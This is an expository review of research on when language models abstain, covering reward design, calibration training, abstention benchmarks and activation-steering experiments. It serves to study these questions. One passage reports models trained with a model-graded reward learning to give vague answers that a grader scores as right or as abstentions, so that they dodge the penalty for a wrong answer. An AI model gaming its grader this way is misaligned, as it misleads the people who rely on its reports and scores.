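Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found that adjusting the reward for abstaining gave them little control over how often the model abstained. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards for abstaining, keeping +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. When abstaining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly every question. At −0.9, coverage (the share of questions answered) dropped abruptly, though by Chow's rule the model should then abstain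 only when it is less than 5% likely to be right. Raising the reward further changed coverage very little.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer only if *p* is above | Coverage, Natural Questions | Coverage, PopQA | Coverage, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

Coverage barely moved although the best threshold tripled, and on PopQA it even rose as abstaining became more valuable.

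Group normalisation could produce much of this pattern. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per question. If four are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention's normalised score is 2 for any abstention reward above −1, whether −0.9 or 0, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the rewards. At exactly −1, an abstention earns the same as a wrong answer, so the group has no effect on training. Above −1, the size of the reward makes a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

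When a model abstains, we can't use Chow's rule and the rewards from its training to work out how confident it was, because the threshold it learned may be quite different from the one the rule gives.

### Penalties on either side of the critical value

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school arithmetic problems with several penalties for wrong answers and no group normalisation. Before this training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right. The critical penalty, at which answering and abstaining earn the same on average, was therefore 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34 points. They trained the model for 100 updates at 0.25, 0.8, 1.25 and 4 times this penalty.

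| Penalty for an error | Answer only if *p* is above | Held-out problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.87 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.36 | 0.90 | At least 99% (two runs) |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Those were the problems it had most reason to answer, so we can learn almost nothing from its abstentions about how likely it was to get a given problem wrong.

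The model trained at 1.25 times the critical penalty was somewhat selective. It abstained on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the rest. It still answered 89% of the harder problems, even though the original model's success rate on them was below the threshold of 0.75. Training had improved the model, so its success rate on some of these problems may have risen above the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov compared problems of different difficulty, so the difference between 11% and 1% could also come from a cue such as problem length.

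The model kept answering in this run because its accuracy rose fast enough. Within 40 updates, more than 75% of its answers to training problems were right, so answering earned more reward than abstaining. At the highest penalty, accuracy rose to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% required, and the model had almost stopped answering by update 80. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model's answers improving and the model ceasing to answer.

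Bottman and Oblomkov tested the idea more directly on a logic task, where the model could make an unproved claim for a certain payoff or attempt a proof that earned a reward only if it was valid. When the payoff for proofs was below the critical level, five of nine runs kept attempting them. In nine matching runs, proofs were rewarded at random, with the same average payoff at the start but no benefit from getting better at them. All nine settled on the certain payoff. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run this control for abstention, so the evidence for a race in that case is less direct.

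Starting with a mild penalty and raising it once the model has improved may work better than starting with a harsh one. On a harder version of the logic task, models first trained under more generous payoffs still attempted a proof at least 67% of the time after the payoff for proofs dropped. Models that had the lower payoff from the start fell to attempting one between 4% and 15% of the time before partly recovering. Two models with the same final payoffs can therefore decline at very different rates, depending on their earlier training.

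### What a more selective reward achieves

Gao and colleagues also tried to prevent early collapse by making the reward depend on whether the model could answer the question. If at least one of the model's eight responses is right, their method, KARL, gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for an error or an abstention. If none is right, it gives +1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. In the first half of training, half the questions use a simpler scheme that rewards only right answers, so that the model improves before it learns to abstain more.

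The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, with the net score (right minus wrong) in the last column.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |

KARL gave more right answers than TruthRL and only slightly more wrong ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, KARL also did better on the reliability score that Gao and colleagues took from earlier work to compare the methods. But on Natural Questions, Qwen's net score was 6.8 with TruthRL and 2.1 with KARL. Whether TruthRL made Qwen too cautious depends on how bad an error is.

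KARL's reward also has a hidden threshold for abstaining, which depends on how many times the model attempts each question. If the model has a 10% chance of getting a question right on each attempt, all the attempts fail 43% of the time with eight attempts and 66% of the time with four, so with four the reward favours abstaining on this question more often. When Gao and colleagues reduced the number of attempts from eight to four and changed nothing else, the trained model abstained on 56.8% of questions instead of 40.6%.

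The choice of training questions had an even larger effect. Training on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time produced a model that abstained on 0.5% of Natural Questions and answered 51% wrongly. This model had seldom earned a reward for abstaining. Training on questions that the original model got right about 10% of the time gave nearly the same results as the standard mixture. A model that hardly ever abstains may therefore have seen too few hard questions in training, so its low abstention rate doesn't show that it lacks information about its own errors.

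Gao and colleagues found that training encouraged vague responses when a language model graded each response as right, wrong or abstaining. The grader could count a vague response as right if it mentioned the correct answer and as an abstention if it did not, so the model being trained avoided the penalty for a wrong answer either way. To address this, the researchers used a fixed rule to pick out responses with phrases such as "I don't know" and sent only the others to the grader.

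### Keeping abstention out of the training

Zhang and colleagues asked whether models trained to abstain choose when to abstain better than a simpler system would. For comparison, they had the original model answer every question, then withheld its lowest-confidence answers until coverage matched TruthRL's. They estimated confidence by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times.

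Across nine combinations of model and question set, the original model got 84.3% of the questions wrong that TruthRL declined, and 84.6% of those withheld by an external filter based on semantic entropy. TruthRL had learned to abstain selectively, but no better than the filter. Its lower error rate came mainly from giving better answers. Both percentages are based on the original model's errors, so they don't measure how the TruthRL models would have done on the questions they declined.

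Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and applied a filter afterwards. Their best filter was a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the probe's average error rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, but a developer can change the filter's threshold without retraining the model.

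In 2025, Damani and colleagues introduced another approach, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model answers every question and states its confidence, *c*. Its reward combines a point for a right answer with the Brier score, a proper score for the stated confidence. They proved that the best policy under this reward is accurate and calibrated, and reported that the training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary training for right answers made calibration worse.

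Che and colleagues explain that this should not collapse in the same way. The average push on the stated confidence *c* is 2(*p* − *c*), where *p* is the true chance of being right, so it fades only as *c* approaches *p*. The model also always gives a confidence, so no response can become too rare to learn from. The problem returned in their simulations when they made the score constant for any confidence below the threshold. Lowering the confidence further then had no effect on the score, and the model's reports ended up at 0.7499 for a threshold of 0.75.

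They also recommend giving correct answers more weight than the confidence score. With equal weights, the average score of a model that accurately reports its probability *p* of being correct rises with *p*². This curve is nearly flat close to zero, so a model that almost always fails a question gains very little by getting slightly better at it. If a correct answer is worth 2 points instead of 1, the average rises with *p* + *p*², so any increase in *p* raises the average by at least the same amount.

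In their own experiments with this version of the reward, they trained a small component to estimate the model's confidence from its internal state after it read the question. The 1.5B model's coverage at a threshold of 0.82 rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of its confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7B model ended with a coverage of 98%, an accuracy of 94% and a squared error of 0.05.

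These results show that the reward avoids collapse, but they are weak evidence that the model learned to spot its errors. If the figures for accuracy and squared error cover the same questions, a system that always reported 69% confidence would have a squared error of about 0.21, slightly better than the 1.5B model's. Always reporting 94% would give about 0.055, almost the same as the 7B model's 0.052. The confidence was also based on the question alone, before the model answered, so it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Che and colleagues did not test whether the training works as well when the model states its confidence in words.

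## Does the model track its own errors or the kind of question?

The models that Che and colleagues trained gave their confidence after reading a question and before answering it. That confidence may reflect how likely the model is to get this particular question wrong, or only how often it fails on similar ones. Scoring each kind of question separately helps to distinguish the two, as it did for the sorter and the checker, but the model may always be relying on a finer cue within a kind. A tester can narrow down the possibilities with further checks, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort.

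### Setting aside questions with no answer

Suppose a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight. The chatbot should ask for the weight. It can do this without assessing its own abilities, because nobody could answer the question without knowing the weight.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test built from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. Some questions leave out a necessary detail or don't make clear what the asker wants. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or have no known answer. The rest concern recent events, where the right answer has changed since the model's training data ended. Someone with no access to the model could identify even these questions if they knew that date.

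The main score is the share of these questions on which a model abstains. For the models of 2024 and early 2025 that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, it ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining. They abstained more often on maths problems with missing information, but less often on questions about recent events. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning improved the models' answers but reduced their abstention by 24% on average.

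A model may score low on unanswerable questions even if it detects that they are unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but still don't abstain. Scores on these questions also don't show whether a model can detect its own errors on ordinary questions.

Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions can make a model seem to detect its own errors when it detects only the kind of question. Suppose a test has 300 unanswerable questions and 700 answerable ones, of which a model would get 500 right and 200 wrong if forced to answer. It abstains on 270 of the unanswerable questions and on a random tenth of the answerable ones. Over the whole set, it abstains on 290 of the 500 questions it would not have got right (58%) and on 50 of the 500 it would have got right (10%). Among the answerable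 questions alone, it abstains on 10% of both those it would get right and those it would get wrong.

Developers can also train a model to notice defects in questions while giving it almost no reason to consider how likely it is to be wrong. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in *Abstain-R1*. On an answerable question, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1. On an unanswerable question, an answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explained what was missing.

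If a question certainly has an answer, this reward favours guessing even when the model has no chance of being right. Now suppose there is a chance *u* that the question has no answer, and that the model would explain the defect correctly. Abstaining then pays only when

*u* > (1 + *p*)/(2 + *p*),

where *p* is the model's chance of being right if there is an answer. The threshold for *u* is 0.50 when *p* is 0 and 0.67 when *p* is 1, so the model's error risk makes little difference.

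The results fit the reward. After training, the model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%. On answerable questions, abstentions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, and the model still answered 22.4% wrongly. Nearly all of the change in abstention was therefore on unanswerable questions, though Liang and colleagues call the outcome calibrated abstention. When they removed the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model abstained on 36.2% of them and got fewer right than it had before training.

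Made-up names are a harder case, because a question about something that doesn't exist looks much like one about something real that the model has never come across. Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 such names for *PHANTOMBENCH*, including "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a conference. The models that abstained most on these names also tended to abstain more on common, real ones, so part of their success may have come from abstaining more in general.

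Jung and Gonen also compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, dataset and type of question. Abstention rates on non-existent concepts correlated at 0.755 with rates on rare real concepts, but at only 0.322 with rates on common ones. They conclude that non-existent concepts can stand in for rare ones. That may be true of overall rates, but a correlation between rates doesn't show that a model abstains on the particular rare concepts it would get wrong.

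Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for separate internal representations of different reasons to abstain in two small models. They built pairs of questions from a shared template, differing only in the part that called for abstention. One question might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and its partner who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. They averaged the model's internal activity over 64 questions of each sort. The difference between the two averages is a direction, a pattern that they could add to the model's activity or subtract from it. They found directions for missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Adding a direction generally made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less.

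The three directions were mostly separate in the model the researchers studied most closely. The cosines of the angles between them were between 0.09 and 0.19, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. But the directions overlapped enough to affect one another. In one example, the model at first gave an unsure answer about who played a character the researchers had invented. When they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it made up an actress. A developer who tries to make a model refuse less could therefore also cause it to make up more answers.

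These directions may all be unrelated to error risk. The questions about missing knowledge are all about fictional things, so the direction for missing knowledge may represent only that a name is unfamiliar. To look for a direction that represents error risk, a researcher could pair similar answerable questions, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

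Once only answerable questions remain, the tester can measure how well a question's wording alone predicts whether the model will get it right. To do this, the tester trains a separate predictor on the text of many questions, each labeled with whether the model got it right when forced to answer. The predictor uses neither the model's answers to new questions nor the model's internal activity. If it separates right from wrong answers on new questions as well as the model's own confidence or abstentions do, the test provides no evidence of privileged access.

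Suppose the predictor learns that the model often fails on minor rivers and on dates before 1500, and reaches an AUROC of 0.75. If the model's confidence also reaches 0.75, that confidence may depend on the same features. The model may instead try to recall each answer and abstain when it can't, but the score would be the same. So a match provides no evidence of privileged access, but doesn't rule it out.

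A gap in the model's favour is more convincing when the predictor is good, because a crude predictor may miss cues that a better one would find. A useful further test is to give the predictor the model's confidence as an extra input. If the predictor's score improves, the confidence contained information that the predictor had not found in the text.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* applied this kind of control to an experiment about conflicting beliefs. A prompt might contain evidence that the capital of France is Rome, although the model had learned that it is Paris. The original researchers measured the strength of each belief inside the model, sorted the measurements into three groups, and had the model predict the group from examples. For the strength of the true belief, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and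 "Rome", with no sign that the prompt contained a conflict, was right 50% of the time for Llama and 57% for Gemma. *Can LLMs Introspect?* suggests that the classifier picked up something as simple as how common the names are.

Familiarity is an obvious cue in abstention tests too. A model that abstained on questions about rare names would avoid many errors, but an outsider could pick out the same questions by counting how often each name appears on the web.

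A classifier that reads the model's internal activity has access to more than the question, even before the model answers. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained such classifiers on open models. On factual questions, they predicted errors better than the confidence the models stated at the same point, with an AUROC 0.11 higher. The models' activity therefore contained information about coming errors that their stated confidence left out. But the activity also represents the question's topic and wording, so the classifiers may have learned which kinds of question the models tend to get wrong. To find out, a tester would have to compare them with a classifier given only the question's text.

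Kale also found that models were better at judging whether an answer was correct after they had given it. For two leading commercial models on mathematics, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.61 before the answer to 0.77 after it. Anyone can read a finished answer and look for mistakes, so this improvement is not evidence of privileged access either.

### Letting another model predict the errors

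A simple classifier may be a weak baseline, so the tester can replace it with a second language model about as capable as the first.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) used two models from different companies, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained each to predict whether its own and the other model's answers to a large set of exam questions were right. A model with private information about its errors should predict them better than the other model can.

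When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since a model that knows the right answer can spot a wrong one whoever gave it. Qwen got 83.5% of the questions right and Llama got 78.3%. When the researchers hid the answers, the predictors had to judge from the question alone whether a given model would get it right, and Llama and Qwen did about equally well. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's results with 78.2% accuracy.

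Those last two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Since Llama got about 78% of the questions right, always predicting "right" would have scored about the same as either model. Both models may have identified few errors, which would leave little room for an advantage to appear. AUROC would be a better measure because always predicting "right" scores only 0.5. More persuasively, Xiao and colleagues found similar results in other model families, and in models they had not trained for the task.

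Records of other models' errors also helped predict when a model would be wrong. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models. Its predictions about Llama3.1-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 when they trained it on Llama's record alone. For Gemma3-27B the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. Records from seven other models should not have helped this much if a model's errors depended mainly on features specific to that model.

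Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, did find an advantage for self-prediction, but the models were predicting their own behaviour rather than their errors. For instance, a model had to predict the second character of its response to a prompt, or whether it would continue a series with an odd or an even number. Models were poor at this until the researchers trained them on 30,000 examples. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt then rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

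The researchers next trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B's behaviour, using as many examples as Llama itself had received. Llama still predicted its own behaviour more accurately, by 17 percentage points, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. In another experiment, they changed a model's behaviour through further training that included no examples of self-prediction. The model's predictions about itself shifted towards its new behaviour.

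These findings are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues, because a model can predict its own answer without being able to predict whether that answer is right. Suppose a model would name Sydney as the capital of Australia. If asked for the second letter of its answer, it could work out the answer internally and correctly report "y". Binder and colleagues suggest such a mechanism, which they call self-simulation. But simulating the answer "Sydney" does not indicate that the capital is Canberra. A second model that is given the answer and can correctly name the capital is more likely to predict the error.

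Self-simulation also seems limited. Binder and colleagues had no success with long outputs such as stories, and their training did not help with related tasks that required self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that strong signs of introspection appeared only after fine-tuning. It also controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are. Testers should do the same, because two models that nearly always give the same answer will predict each other almost as well as themselves, which could hide a real advantage in self-prediction.

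Self-simulation could still reveal one thing that bears on error, which is how strongly the model favours its answer over the alternatives.

### Testing on confident errors and unfamiliar topics

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They used ten fairly small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The questions formed five datasets because some came in both four-option and ten-option versions. Each model gave its confidence before answering. The researchers tested the models on whole topics left out of training. For example, they tested a model trained on surgery and pathology on ophthalmology.

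Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics they had not trained on, and it rose for every model and dataset. Some of this gain may come from a change of format, since the untrained models wrote their confidence as a percentage and the trained ones gave it through a small added component that read their internal activity.

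Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained confidence was following. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the correct option. They compared this with its output consistency, which measures how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, right or wrong:

output consistency = 1 − *H*/ln *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities and *M* is the number of options. It is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. The table gives four invented cases with four options, of which A is correct.

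| Probability of A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the last case the model nearly always picks the same wrong option. If it abstained whenever its output consistency was below 0.5, it would rightly answer in the first case and abstain in the middle two. But it would also answer in the last case, and almost certainly be wrong. Asking ten times would not help, because it would probably give the same wrong answer each time. The filter that Kalai and colleagues tested, which abstains when two answers disagree, has this weakness too.

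Qwen3.5-9B behaved much like this after training on medical questions. On new medical topics, its confidence correlated at 0.94 with its output consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. Its confidence was high on questions it nearly always got right, lower on those in between, and high again on many it nearly always got wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess, although the model did worse than that on many questions.

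On arithmetic, the same model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its output consistency. The topic kept out of training was easy multiplication, but the training included harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction, so the test questions were much closer to the training questions than ophthalmology is to surgery. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence went back to following output consistency. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine followed output consistency on every dataset.

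The pattern also held for individual questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled anything in training, the closer the models' confidence was to their output consistency and the further it was from their accuracy. The models learned to track their output consistency early in training and their accuracy later. On science and medicine questions, this later learning helped only with the questions used in training.

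Output consistency depends on the probabilities a model gives to its options, so the added component might have copied it from the model's final output. To test this, Yax and colleagues retrained the models so that the component took its input from the middle of the network. Confidence still followed output consistency, but the special relation between confidence and accuracy on arithmetic mostly disappeared.

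They compare the accuracy signal to third-person knowledge, because an outside observer who had watched the model do thousands of sums could learn equally well which ones it gets wrong. The output consistency signal is more like first-person knowledge, because it comes from the model's own state and is available for any question. So the near-perfect correlation on arithmetic mostly shows that the models had learned which kinds of question they tend to get wrong, and the output consistency signal, though less accurate, is the better candidate for self-monitoring.

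The macaque with delayed feedback behaved similarly, as his declines followed his own dividing line rather than his risk of error. Yax and colleagues cite similar evidence that people's confidence in what they perceive follows the consistency of their answers more closely than the accuracy of those answers.

An ordinary test can miss this weakness, because a model that is usually right when it is consistent will score well by relying on consistency alone. To check for it, the tester can force the model to answer the same questions many times, then select those to which it always gives the same wrong answer and an equal number to which it always gives the same right answer. All the questions should come from topics far from the training data. The answers are equally consistent in both sets, so a model that relied on consistency would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

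Yax and colleagues studied small models that answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. A larger model that works through a problem may detect an error it would miss if it answered immediately, so testers should repeat this check on such models before assuming the result applies to them.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, report more encouraging evidence on unfamiliar questions. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Their training rewarded both correct answers and accurate self-reports. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B said "yes" for about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, it did so for about 71% and 31%. Both figures are necessary because a model that is usually right can match its results well by usually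 saying "yes". This was the main reason that the self-reports of Gemini 3 Flash, which they did not train, matched its results 91% of the time. It said "yes" for about 88% of the questions it got wrong.

Park and colleagues also tried to rule out familiarity as a cue. They first taught models fictional facts, then used only trivia questions to train them to report whether they knew an answer. The models also became better at reporting whether they knew the fictional facts, and learning which trivia topics were hard could hardly explain that. Output consistency could explain it, though, because a model that has learned a fact will usually favour one answer. Researchers could rule out cues in the wording more firmly by teaching each model a random half of the fictional facts, so that nothing in a question showed whether the model had been taught the answer.

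### Whether good abstention requires introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* sets two conditions for showing introspection, privileged access and second-order computation. Second-order computation means that the report must come from an internal representation, such as "my answer was a guess", that is about another of the model's representations.

A model can report its state accurately without representing that state as its own. The paper describes a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a measure of internal activity passes a certain level. The rule might be very reliable, but it would only respond to the model's state, not represent it as the model's. Responding to internal activity isn't enough to count as introspection, because every layer of a language model does that, even when the model is judging whether a film review is positive.

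*Can LLMs Introspect?* illustrates the difficulty by repeating an experiment of Jack Lindsey's, this time on open models. In the original, Claude models sometimes noticed that a researcher had added a concept to their internal activity. The paper added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but the researchers added nothing to its internal activity. Two models that had passed the original version often reported an intervention in this condition too. Even when they could choose "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, they could not reliably tell the two conditions apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

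A language model that abstains when its outputs are inconsistent could be equally simple. It would use information about its own state, which might meet the privileged-access condition if other models could not predict that information from the question. But a wide spread of probabilities could lead directly to "I don't know", much as weak tendencies to answer lead to declining in the response-strength model. The language model would not have to represent that spread as a sign that it was likely to be wrong.

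A model can abstain in a calibrated way without privileged access or second-order computation, as the example of the perfectly calibrated sorter showed. Privileged access matters to a developer who hopes the model will catch errors that an outside predictor would miss. Someone who wants to say that the model introspects would care about second-order computation. The argument between Proust and Carruthers over monkeys depends on a similar distinction.

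*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes what stronger evidence for second-order computation would look like. An internal signal of faulty processing should appear when processing goes wrong in different ways, and other parts of the model should use it, for example to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate what the signal represents from the cue that triggers it. For abstention, they can do this with questions that a model consistently gets wrong, where error risk and output consistency are both high. If the model's confidence fell on such questions, far from its training data, it would have to be using something other than output consistency. Yax and colleagues suspect that detecting such errors from the inside may be impossible, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and both may produce the same internal signal.

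## Does abstention change when confidence or stakes are changed?

A model's confidence can predict its abstentions without causing them. Suppose obscure names in a question make a model less sure of its answer and, separately, more likely to abstain. The model will abstain most often when its confidence is low, but raising its confidence would not make it answer. To learn whether confidence causes abstention, researchers have to change the confidence while keeping the question the same.

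They can also change the stakes. Let *C* be the model's confidence, *T* its threshold and τ a number that is larger when the change from abstaining to answering is more gradual. A simple model of the choice is

P(abstain) = σ((*T* − *C*)/τ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when *C* equals *T*. By Chow's rule, a bigger penalty for errors or a bigger reward for abstaining should raise *T*. It should leave *C* alone, because the cost of a mistake has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

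### Measuring confidence before the model can abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-phase experiment that changed both confidence and stakes. In the first phase, models answered 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA, rewritten with four options each, and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer, and used a separate 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match accuracy. The option to abstain could not have influenced this measure of confidence, because the models did not have it yet.

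In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline in the second. When its confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. With τ at about 0.2, the formula above gives an abstention rate of about 73% at 57% confidence and about 27% at 97% confidence.

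The researchers compared confidence with three other possible influences on abstention. They measured each question's difficulty by having GPT-4o answer it 20 times with the options shuffled. They also measured how closely Wikipedia articles found by a search matched the question, and they summarised the question's wording and topic with ten numbers from an embedding, a numerical representation of text. When the statistical model included all of these, confidence had an effect about ten times as large as that of any other predictor.

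That ratio makes confidence look like a stronger predictor than it was. On pseudo-R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, confidence alone scored 0.11 and all the predictors together scored 0.14, so most of the variation in GPT-4o's abstentions remained unexplained. The rival predictors were also crude. The ten numbers kept only 23% of the variance in the embeddings, and the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions. A better predictor trained on the text of the questions might have accounted for some of the effect attributed to confidence.

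Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671B model and Qwen 80B gave similar results, but the main analyses used GPT-4o's difficulty scores for all three. A question that is hard for GPT-4o may be easy for another model. When the researchers later measured difficulty for Gemma itself, its scores correlated at only 0.44 with GPT-4o's. For DeepSeek and Qwen, confidence may therefore look important partly because it reflects how hard each question is for those models.

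They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, or about 40. Leaving it out was reasonable with so few abstentions to analyse, but it means their conclusion applies only to models that abstained fairly often with this prompt. All of these models are older than today's leading ones and answered without written reasoning.

Even when abstention tracks confidence, a model can decline many questions it would have got right. GPT-4o got 637 questions right when it had to answer and 300 right when it could abstain. Assuming its answers to the other questions stayed the same, it would have got about 337 of the 566 declined questions right, or 60%, which is not much below the 69% it got right among those it chose to answer. DeepSeek abstained on 82% of the questions and, by the same estimate, would have got about 66% of those right.

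### Steering the model's confidence

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public. Like Itai and colleagues, they added a pattern to the model's internal activity.

To find the pattern, they took questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the second phase and calculated the gap between its confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. They chose 25 questions with a large gap and 25 with a small one, averaged Gemma's activity over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Then they gave Gemma 500 other questions and either added the pattern to its activity to raise its confidence or subtracted the pattern to lower its confidence.

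Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. Steering changed how readily Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. As coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, selective accuracy fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so Gemma got about half of the additional answers right.

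This is causal evidence that the pattern affects abstention, but the pattern may not represent confidence. The researchers built it from a gap that includes the probability of abstaining, so it could represent an inclination to choose the fifth option. Adding or subtracting it would then change the decision directly.

They come closest to an answer with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it could have taken. One route was a change in confidence, which they measured as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The other was a change in policy, meaning that Gemma became more or less likely to abstain at the same confidence in its best answer. The change in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect and the change in policy for 26%. Controlling for difficulty raised the confidence share to 71%, or to 70.5%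 with Gemma's own difficulty scores.

But their measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the most probable of the five options, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than any answer. Without steering, the most probable answer had an average probability of 37% and abstaining had 25%, a gap of 12 points. The strongest steering moved this gap by about 21 points in either direction, to roughly 33 or −9. Anything that changed Gemma's abstentions would have had to change the gap, even a direct push towards abstaining, so the 67% doesn't show whether the steering worked through confidence.

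A response-strength model would also fit these results. Suppose abstaining has a constant strength of 2 and three wrong answers have a strength of 1 each. If the best answer has a strength of 8, its share of the total is 62% and abstaining has 15%. If the best answer's strength falls to 1.5, its share drops to 23% and abstaining rises to 31%, becoming the most likely response. The probability of abstaining doubles even though its strength stays the same.

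Two details support the researchers' interpretation. They used only correct answers to build the pattern, so it can't just represent the difference between being right and wrong. Steering also worked best near the middle of the network, well before the final output, so it is less likely to have merely made the model print a "5". A cleaner experiment would build the pattern from the first phase, when abstaining was impossible, check that steering with it changes confidence there, and then test whether it changes abstention in the second phase.

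### Two measures of confidence that disagree

Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its answer from the first phase and asked how likely it was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the confidence based on probabilities. Yet for all four models, the two measures together predicted abstention better than the probability-based confidence alone.

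They take this as a sign that abstention depends on a second, evaluative signal as well as on how strongly the model favours an answer. Stated confidence and abstention could instead both reflect a general caution about certain kinds of question, whether or not the model tends to get them wrong. That would explain how stated confidence could predict abstention so well while being barely related to accuracy.

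The researchers did rule out one version of this, because Gemma's internal activity at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, predicted neither measure of confidence. But anyone can read the options too, so this result isn't evidence of privileged access, the first of the two conditions for introspection. The researchers acknowledge that their results are consistent with the second condition, second-order computation, but don't establish it.

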